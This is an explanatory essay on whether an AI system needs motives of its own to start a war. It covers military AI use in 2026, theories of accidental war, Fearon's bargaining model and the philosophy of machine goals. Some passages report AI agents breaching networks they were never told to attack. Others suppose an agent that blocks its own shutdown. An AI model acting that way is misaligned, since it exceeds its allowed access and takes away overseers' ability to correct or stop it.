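# Whether an AI system needs motives of its own to start a war

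## The question and where AI now stands in military decisions

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find targets, sift intelligence and write reports. People disagree about whether such a system could start a war itself. The best-known argument that it could not is in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but that "the robots will remain under our command". They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never acquired a drive to survive or to dominate.

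LeCun and Zador combine a claim about machines with a claim about people. If one separates the two and adds the reply that critics make, there are three positions to test:

- An AI system without desires will not start a war. A desire here is a felt want, of the kind people and perhaps animals have.
- An assigned goal is enough. A goal is an outcome towards which a system organises its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything, and a system pursuing one could bring on a war that nobody intended.
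- People with capable tools are the real danger. They will choose the wars, and the machines will make those wars faster, cheaper or more destructive.

Many who deny that machines want anything also think people are the danger. LeCun and Zador, for example, call it almost certain that someone will weaponise AI and say humanity would have only itself to blame for the result. The two views go together naturally, since if a machine has no wants, the obvious place to look for the cause of a war is whoever gave the order. But neither view implies the other. Someone could fear human misuse most and still suspect that future machines will have desires, and a machine without desires might still do something no commander ordered.

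Blaming people does not remove the worry about assigned goals either. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), AI agents with no instruction to attack anything had, within a few months, breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broken into Australian government computers. Over the same months, the US Army was looking for agents that would attack on purpose. The break-ins raise the concern that a system may take harmful steps nobody asked for while pursuing a goal. An army that fielded an agent designed to attack would face that problem in addition to the danger of what people may want the agent to do.

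LeCun and Zador grant that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, so the dispute is over whether pursuing such a goal can lead to results those people did not intend. The practical stakes are fairly large. If the only danger is that people make bad or reckless decisions, the remedies are still law, diplomacy and command discipline. But if an assigned goal can be enough to start a war, even careful commanders with peaceful intentions need safeguards against the unintended effects of their own instructions.

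### Language models and AI agents

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers in the model until it can predict well how a passage continues. They then train it further by rewarding some answers over others, until it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude all run on language models. A model that only produces text affects the world through its readers, who may or may not act on what they read.

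An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps with little supervision. Most current agents are built around a language model. A surrounding program gives the model the task and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes its next action, the program performs it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it. The cycle doesn't require the model to feel anything, and a person doesn't read each step before it happens unless the designers have built in a pause for approval.

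METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the usual measure of how much an agent can do alone, the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the length of software task, measured by how long a person takes to complete it, that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. The model therefore had about even odds of completing a job that would take a skilled person two working days, though the agent's own running time may differ. A 50% success rate would be too low for anything near a weapon.

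The yardstick also overstates how well agents handle tasks that call for judgment, which matter in war. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities that are also becoming harder to measure. The models did worse on the update's judgment tasks. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks, and that agents manage much shorter stretches of it. Developers train agents most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer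 can't check whether to board a ship or how an adversary will read a troop movement, and the answer may come too late to learn from.

### Adviser, instrument and delegate

AI can play three roles in a conflict, and they differ in who decides to use force.

As an adviser, an AI system informs the people who decide but takes no action itself, a role the military calls decision support. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, which relays reporting by CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest, and the false report that followed nearly led the military to attack the ship. Advice can also come from AI agents, as with the tool Tucker (2026) described in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

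An AI system used as an instrument helps carry out a decision that people have already made. The clearest example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting and battle-management software that US forces used against Iran in 2026, after President Trump had ordered the war.

An agent acting as a delegate receives an aim and some limits from people, then chooses and takes the steps itself. The Army's planned cyber agents would work this way. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) uncovered documents about a programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would find and disable targets on an adversary's networks with minimal human oversight. It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists. For defence, an Army Cyber Command task force has mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network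 operations* (2026).

The same software can have more than one of these roles. Maven was an instrument in the decision to go to war but an adviser on each target, because it proposed targets and officers chose. The claim that a human made the decision therefore depends on which decision is meant. The argument that people are the danger fits instruments best. The argument from assigned goals applies most strongly to delegates, which can take a step that no person has considered. Neither argument fits advisers neatly, since a person decides but relies on something a machine supplied.

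### What the United States had deployed by late 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven flagship projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to destroying it. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

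Hegseth justified the hurry by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. If Hegseth used the word in that sense, he was accepting in advance some of the failure described in the assigned-goal argument. The memorandum is a statement of intent, though, and what the department has fielded is more mixed.

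The most widespread system is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In May 2026 the department reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user over some five months, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). By the time it added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported. About half a million of them use the tools nearly every day, according to a senior official whose conference remarks Harper (2026) covered in September in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. That same week, another official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in one week, according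 to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The lower figure is safer, because 2 million users in one week is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million people who had ever used the portal.

Much of this use is office work. The department counts about 100,000 agents that staff have built on the portal. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain describes an agent, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The article also describes an Army chatbot that helps recruiters with policy questions. These uses don't look like a path to war, but the people who write what commanders read are picking up the same habits, and the department plans to put frontier models (the most capable available) on its secret and top-secret networks.

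Maven is much closer to the fighting. The Pentagon began it in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines sensor data, satellite images and troop positions and offers commanders options for a strike (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). The data company Palantir builds it. An official at the same conference said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps announced a licence that opens Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

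The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. People familiar with the Maven programme told the Washington Post that during the preparations Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, as relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). US officials credit Maven with helping their forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how many targets the software found first, or how often officers rejected its proposals.

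Anthropic had objected to the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours before the bombing began, Trump barred government agencies from using the company's technology. Agencies had six months to remove it, and military planners expected to keep using Claude until they had a replacement.

Nine months later, in late November, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The US commander for the region had reportedly told Washington in July that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems produce as many military targets as possible but do not address whether more strikes bring victory. He also said that operators have very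 little time to review each target, which makes it harder to keep meaningful human control over the strikes.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so how much the software contributed remains unknown. The case supports LeCun and Zador on who started the war, because people chose it and gave the order. It is weaker support for their assurance that people will stay in command, if command means more than having given the first order. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* draws the lesson that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

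The department has been slow to staff the office that should help with this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising.

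Hegseth has proposed a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, although the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law is passed. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not specify how much those systems will decide for themselves.

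## What it means to start a war

Nobody disputes who started the war with Iran in 2026. In other cases the answer is less clear, because people use "start" for at least four different things. The outbreak of the First World War contains all of them:

- Deciding on war. In July 1914 the leaders of Austria-Hungary resolved to crush Serbia, with secret backing from Germany.
- Striking first. Austro-Hungarian guns shelled Belgrade on 29 July.
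- Setting off the chain of events. A month earlier Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, had shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo.
- Creating the conditions. For decades the European powers had built up alliances, mass armies and railways to move them, and had watched each other's growth with alarm.

Princip wanted to end Austrian rule over the South Slavs. He had no plan for a world war and no means of fighting one, but many people would still say he started the First World War.

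Different actors can be responsible in each sense. In 1939 Britain decided to go to war with Germany, which had not attacked it. In 1941 Japan struck first at Pearl Harbor, but Hal Brands, a scholar of US foreign policy, points out in a newspaper column that Franklin Roosevelt had already cut off Japan's oil, understanding that war might follow. The claim that no AI system will start a war could therefore be true in one sense and false in another.

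In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent, sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal, so a single shot is not yet a war. On that definition, every war involves somebody with a goal. But whoever fired first need not have had that goal, and it may have formed only after the shooting began.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental war

A war is deliberate when leaders decide to fight because they prefer fighting to the alternatives they see. It is inadvertent when leaders act deliberately but do not intend the war that results, as when they mobilise only to frighten the other side. It is accidental when a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act sets it off.

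Not all scholars draw the lines there. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, describes the basic idea of accidental war as a crisis that spirals out of control until war breaks out, although nobody decided on it. Kapitonenko (2026), in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, counts conflicts that arise without a clear initial intention to fight, often through escalation. Both descriptions include inadvertent wars, so a scholar who denies that accidental wars happen may be ruling out inadvertent wars as well as wars caused by machines or rogue officers.

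A deliberate war can be a mistake. Kapitonenko considers a decision to fight mistaken if its expected value was negative given the information reasonably available at the time, however the war turned out. Losing a war therefore does not prove that the decision to fight was mistaken. Saddam Hussein defied American demands in 2003 and lost his regime and then his life, but giving in also carried serious risks for him.

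Brinkmanship, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed during the Cold War, is harder to classify. A leader deliberately takes steps that might get out of hand, hoping the danger will make the opponent back down. If war follows, it is inadvertent under the definitions above, but the leader bears some responsibility for knowingly risking it.

### Fearon's bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war harms both sides, both would do better to agree on its likely result beforehand than to fight. He asked what prevents them from reaching such an agreement.

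In his model, sides A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. The whole prize is worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*, and each suffers losses from the fighting whoever wins. The expected value of war is therefore 100*p* minus A's losses for A, and 100(1 − *p*) minus B's losses for B.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A, so A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. War is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will concede anything up to 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so a range exists as long as fighting causes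 some loss.

This result depends on three assumptions. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not like gambling for its own sake. They must also be able to divide the prize finely enough for a split to fall within the range.

Now suppose that A comes to believe its chance of winning is 0.85, while B still puts it at 0.6. A values war at 85 − 10 = 75 and demands at least that much. B still offers at most 70, so no bargain is possible. Neither side wants war for its own sake, and A would rather have 75 in peace than fight for it. Bargaining fails whenever the gap between their estimates exceeds the combined costs of war, which here means any estimate by A above 0.80. If war cost each side 15 instead, A would accept 70 and B would concede up to 75, so the same error would leave room for a deal.

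This arithmetic is the same whether A's mistaken figure of 0.85 comes from a boastful general, a bad intelligence report or faulty software.

Fearon does not think rival estimates of the odds are enough to explain war, at least between fully rational leaders. Such leaders would know that their own estimates rested on partial information, and both sides could gain by sharing what they knew. An explanation must therefore show what stops them from sharing it, or why they fight even when they agree about the odds. He considers three possibilities.

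#### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

Leaders know more than their opponents do about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have reasons to lie about both. A government that exaggerates its resolve may win concessions, and one that hides its strength may keep the advantage of surprise.

Suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A can't tell whether war would cost B 10 or only 2. If the cost is 2, B will concede no more than 62, so A can be sure of getting 62 by asking for it. If A asks for 70 instead, B will concede if its cost is 10 and fight if its cost is 2, and war is worth only 50 to A. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is 10, asking for 70 is worth 66 on average. A rational government would therefore ask for 70 and accept a one-in-five risk of a war it would rather avoid.

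A can't find out whether B is resolute by asking, because B would always claim to be resolute if that made A moderate its demands. To be believed, B has to do something costly that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can themselves bring war closer.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluster. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, since he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. Partly as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

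The war of 1904 between Japan and Russia arose from a disagreement about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining to the Russians how it planned to beat them would have spoiled the plan.

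#### Commitment problems

Two sides may agree about everything and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can believably promise not to shoot, because there is no sheriff to enforce the promise.

A large advantage from striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if it waits for B to attack. A then needs at least 65 of the 100 to hold back. B would win with probability 0.55 by attacking first, so it needs at least 45, which leaves A no more than 55, and no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this happens often. He argues that even in 1914, leaders did not think one side was bound to attack whatever they agreed. He thinks it more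 plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

Shifts in power create another version of the problem. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 30% this year and will be 80% from next year onwards. A will then be able to claim roughly 80% of the prize every year, because B could do no better by fighting. Even if A offers B everything this year, it can't commit to being generous later. If B cares enough about the future, it will prefer to fight now for a 70% chance of keeping the whole prize for good. In this kind of war, called a preventive war, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear that A will invade.

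#### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. If A must get either 100 or nothing, no outcome falls between 50 and 70.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the weakest of the three explanations. When states can't divide what they are fighting over, one can pay the other or they can trade concessions on other matters. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Rivals could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have for building contracts. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But the loser would have to honour the result, which helps explain why the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that indivisible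 stakes are really a commitment problem.

#### Objections to the model

Some critics reject Fearon's assumption that leaders calculate. In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, the sociologist Michael Mann concludes from a study of wars across many centuries that rulers rarely calculated carefully and rarely got what they wanted. If he is right, few wars begin the way Fearon's model describes. But the model still shows that leaders who calculate carefully, without hatred or bloodlust, can end up fighting.

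The political scientist Erik Gartzke accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. In *War Is in the Error Term*, he argues that, beyond a certain point, explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Kapitonenko notes that peace can be expensive too, citing work on arms spending and other costs of keeping a settlement. If staying armed in peacetime cost each side 12, and a war would end that expense, the range in the first example would disappear even with perfect information. The model also treats each state as one person, although the leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon leaves this mechanism aside but considers it very important in practice. A ruler who bore none of the costs and expected a private gain worth 15 would accept no less than 75, and B would refuse.

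### Whether a purely accidental war has ever happened

Michael Howard, a historian of war at Oxford, had not found an accidental war when he wrote about the causes of war in the early 1980s. He argued that starting a war is almost by definition a deliberate and carefully considered act. He granted that leaders are often surprised by the war they get, but he distinguished this from a war begun by mistake and continued with no political purpose. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the same problem in *The "Accidental War" Question*. According to Brands, Trachtenberg has shown that countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it. Brands applies the point to the Six-Day War of 1967, which some treat as inadvertent. He writes that Egypt's leaders knew the danger when they moved forces into Sinai and blockaded Israel's Red Sea port.

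Crises that stopped short of war support this view. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) notes that American leaders held back after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concludes that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Pottinger and Turpin's *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024) adds the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of a Chinese fighter with a US spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither brought war near. Pottinger and Turpin argue that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not its cause. This conclusion suits the policy they favor, which is to deter China more strongly and worry less about provoking it. They draw heavily on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who looked at nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and had difficulty identifying a single accidental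 one.

The First World War is the usual counterexample. In *War by Timetable*, the historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the great powers' mobilisation plans. According to People for Nuclear Disarmament NSW, an Australian campaign group, his point was that leaders could not see how the plans would interact until it was too late. Communication also failed. Lecture notes from MIT record that French messages urging Russia to show restraint arrived too late to prevent its mobilisation, and that Germany's foreign secretary falsely assured Russia that Germany would tolerate a partial mobilisation.

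Most of this is evidence for inadvertent war. Ministers and monarchs approved the ultimatums and mobilisations, even if they misjudged what would follow. Quackenbush reports that modern research traces the First World War to deliberate choices. Trachtenberg accepts the standard view that it was a preventive war, according to a review in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians. Joseph Nye takes a middle position in a 2014 Project Syndicate article, arguing that Austria went to war deliberately but that key members of the German elite did not believe in a preventive war.

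The seizure of Mukden in 1931 is a better candidate for an accidental war. Officers of the Japanese army captured the Chinese city, and then the rest of Manchuria, without authorisation from the government in Tokyo. Blainey considered it a rare exception to the rule that governments decide on war, but he refused to call it accidental because the officers knew what they were doing. By the definition used here, it was accidental from Tokyo's point of view because an unauthorised act started it. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides could accept that the officers chose to fight and the government did not.

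The historical record is good evidence that leaders usually find a way out of a war nobody wants, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear war. Armies once took days or weeks to mobilise, so governments had time to discover an error. A land-based missile crosses between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and a single uncaught mistake could be enough to start a nuclear war.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

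On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American warning and command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

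On 3 June 1980 the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that changed erratically. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers called the warning centre, whose sensors had detected no launches, and stood the crews down. A faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, had been inserting false digits into the messages, and it caused another alarm three days later.

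On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to starting a war.

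In all three cases, people identified the false alarm by checking it against something independent of the faulty system, either other sensors or their own sense of how an attack would look. That took a few spare minutes and a willingness to doubt the machine. Schelling had argued for more time in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960). He wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to fire them at the first warning.

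The alarms support Howard's side in one respect, since people had to decide before anything could happen, and they decided well. But a malfunction can still cause a war. If an officer had believed the screens and a president had ordered retaliation, their country would have struck first while believing it was striking back. That war would have been accidental in the sense used here, even though the order was deliberate.

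### Which kinds of starting require a motive

Deciding to go to war requires a motive, and until now that motive has been human. Mann finds that a handful of rulers and advisers have almost always made the decision. But they did not necessarily want war. Howard thought that in the past two centuries people had generally fought because they reasoned about distant dangers, above all the growth of a rival's power, rather than because they were aggressive by nature. Fearon's model includes even less psychology, since each side has just a ranking of outcomes and beliefs about the odds. A goal is enough to supply the ranking.

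Someone who strikes first has a motive, but it may not be a desire for war. The officers at Mukden wanted to take Manchuria. A president who struck first because of the false alarm of 1979 would have been trying to defend the country in a war that seemed to have begun already. A weapon that fires because of a fault has no motive, though its shot leads to war only if people respond to it.

Nobody has to want a war to set off the events that lead to it or to create the conditions for it. Princip had a motive, but he was not trying to start a war between the great powers. The chip that failed in 1980 had no motive, and the engineers who laid Europe's railways were mostly not planning for war.

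The claim that a war needs someone who wants it is therefore true only of deciding on war, and there it means only that somebody must prefer fighting to the alternatives as they understand them. In the first example, A's leaders prefer fighting once they believe their chance of winning is 0.85, though they would have accepted 60 the day before. The information that changed their minds could have come from a source with no motives of its own, such as the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship.

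## What it means for a machine to have a motive

Fearon's model requires only a ranking of outcomes and some beliefs about the odds, but most people use the word "motive" to mean more than that. A president who orders an attack may be angry, afraid of looking weak, eager for power and intent on reopening a shipping lane, and all of these count as motives. Because humans have all of these at once, people rarely need to separate them in everyday speech, but a machine could have some without the others.

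### Goals, drives, desires and ego

A goal is an outcome a system works towards. It need not involve any feeling, so the evidence for it has to come from behaviour. One test is to put obstacles in the machine's way. A system with a goal finds another route to the same outcome, whereas one with only a habit repeats steps that have stopped working. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

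An instrumental goal is something a system pursues only because doing so helps it reach another goal. One can test whether a goal is instrumental by removing its connection to the other goal. If an agent is searching for a password only because it needs a locked file, it should stop searching once somebody gives it the file.

A drive is a tendency that persists across situations, such as a tendency to survive or to dominate. Suppose an agent blocks an attempt to switch it off while it is writing a report. Staying on could be an instrumental goal, since the agent can't finish the report once it is off. If it also resists after delivering the report, and does the same on unrelated tasks, a drive is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at what drives an animal in most situations. Researchers disagree about which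 drives language models have, if any. Smith and colleagues argue that saying every model is driven to reduce the errors its training penalises is like saying every animal aims to spread its genes, which is not something animals think about.

It is hard to find evidence of a desire because a desire is felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a woman, Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes it a desire. On the most widely held theory, her desire is her readiness to do whatever she believes will get her tea, and the feelings are a side effect. On a rival theory, pleasure and displeasure are essential. On another, desire is a kind of learning from rewards, so even a creature that can't move or feel could have desires.

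The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, and concludes that there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with desires. In the terms used here, he argues that they have goals. Someone who says that AI has desires and someone who denies it may therefore agree about everything the machine does. Showing that a machine has a felt want would require evidence that it feels. Scientists can study how pleasure in rats depends on the brain's reward system, which people also have. A language model has no such anatomy to compare, and there is no agreed test for whether it feels anything.

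An ego is a sense of self with interests to defend. A leader who would rather risk a war than be humiliated has an ego in this sense. To have one, a machine would have to treat some outcomes as good or bad for itself, apart from its task, and act to protect those interests when the task didn't require it. Writing "I" is poor evidence of this, because language models learned the word from text by people who use it constantly. Having information about itself isn't enough either. A robot vacuum cleaner tracks its battery level, but that gives no reason to think it minds running out.

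### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) offered a way to discuss what a machine wants without first settling what it feels. He asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could work out what the electricity in its circuits will do (the physical stance) or follow its program step by step (the design stance). Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for either method to be practical, including for their designers. An opponent does better to assume that the computer is a rational player and expect the move that best serves its goals, given the information it has. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and wants because doing so predicts what it will do.

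In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial". He went further in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), where he argued that being a believer is nothing more than behaving in ways the intentional stance reliably predicts.

Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, seems to apply to too many things. He gave the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett replied that everybody knew this already, so the talk of beliefs adds nothing. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to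 predict anything.

Dennett also thought that some systems deserve the description more than others. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. He imagined giving it an eye that spots shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make the device harder to use for another task. Eventually, he argued, it would have beliefs about the heat in that room.

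### Whether prediction shows real wants

The obvious objection is that a description can be useful without being true. Dennett himself tells of an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". The reasoning was useful even though lightning doesn't want anything.

According to *Searle*, SIUE's lecture notes on the philosopher John Searle, a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop has at most a borrowed kind of wanting, which depends on its programmers. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a test for whether something has wants. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells, and no single mechanism explains just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food shows what the behaviours have in common. A simple thermostat fails the test because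 one mechanism explains everything it does.

List treats successful prediction as evidence of real agency, in the way a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but not as its definition. When critics say an AI system is only running an algorithm, he replies that a person is also only a biophysical system at one level of description. Political scientists still can't explain how people vote without mentioning what they want.

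*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that on a wide range of philosophical accounts, agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems really have the agency people attribute to them. This dispute matters a great deal for deciding whether a machine can suffer or deserve blame, but much less for predicting whether it will attack. A missile turning towards a ship is just as dangerous to the crew if its goal of hitting them came from someone else.

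In practice, the intentional stance works less well on language models than on animals. Smith and colleagues explain that beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two can usually guess the third. If a hungry dog ignores a covered dish, for example, it probably doesn't know the dish contains meat. Observers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. The model's apparent beliefs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and it may respond to a description of a situation by playing a part. This makes it harder for a commander to predict what such a system will do.

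### Five cases compared

The idea that a machine could have a purpose of its own owes much to weapons research. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as feedback, meaning that a system acts to shrink the gap between its current state and an intended one. A thermostat does this with temperature, and a homing missile does it with the position of its target. A bullet has no purpose in this sense, because its path no longer depends on the target once it has left the gun.

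The table applies the distinctions to five cases. "Attack" means only a use of force, which may or may not lead to war.

| Case | Goal | Instrumental goals | Drive | Desire and ego | Able to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A set temperature | None | None | None | No, it only switches the heating |
| Homing missile | Hitting its target | None | None | None | Yes, once somebody launches it |
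| Chess program | Checkmate | Yes, such as winning a rook | None | None | No, it only moves pieces |
| Language-model agent | The task it has received | Yes, such as getting into a file | Disputed | No accepted evidence | Yes, if it has access to weapons or networks |
| Human leader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by giving orders |

A chess program plans far better than a missile, but only the missile can hurt anyone. A system can attack without any drive, desire or ego if it has a goal and the means, and harming someone is either the goal itself or a step towards it. People's goals often come from their desires and egos, as when a humiliated leader decides on revenge, but a machine can get its goal from training or an instruction.

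The missile is still a poor model of a machine that starts a war, because somebody chose its target and launched it. A language-model agent can choose intermediate steps that nobody specified.

### When the task is no longer a game

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses chess to argue that having a goal doesn't make a machine want to survive. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, although it can't win while unplugged. He explains that its goal is confined to one game, or even one move, whereas a person's goals persist from one situation to the next. He argues more broadly that people expect machines to cling to life because evolution made people cling to life.

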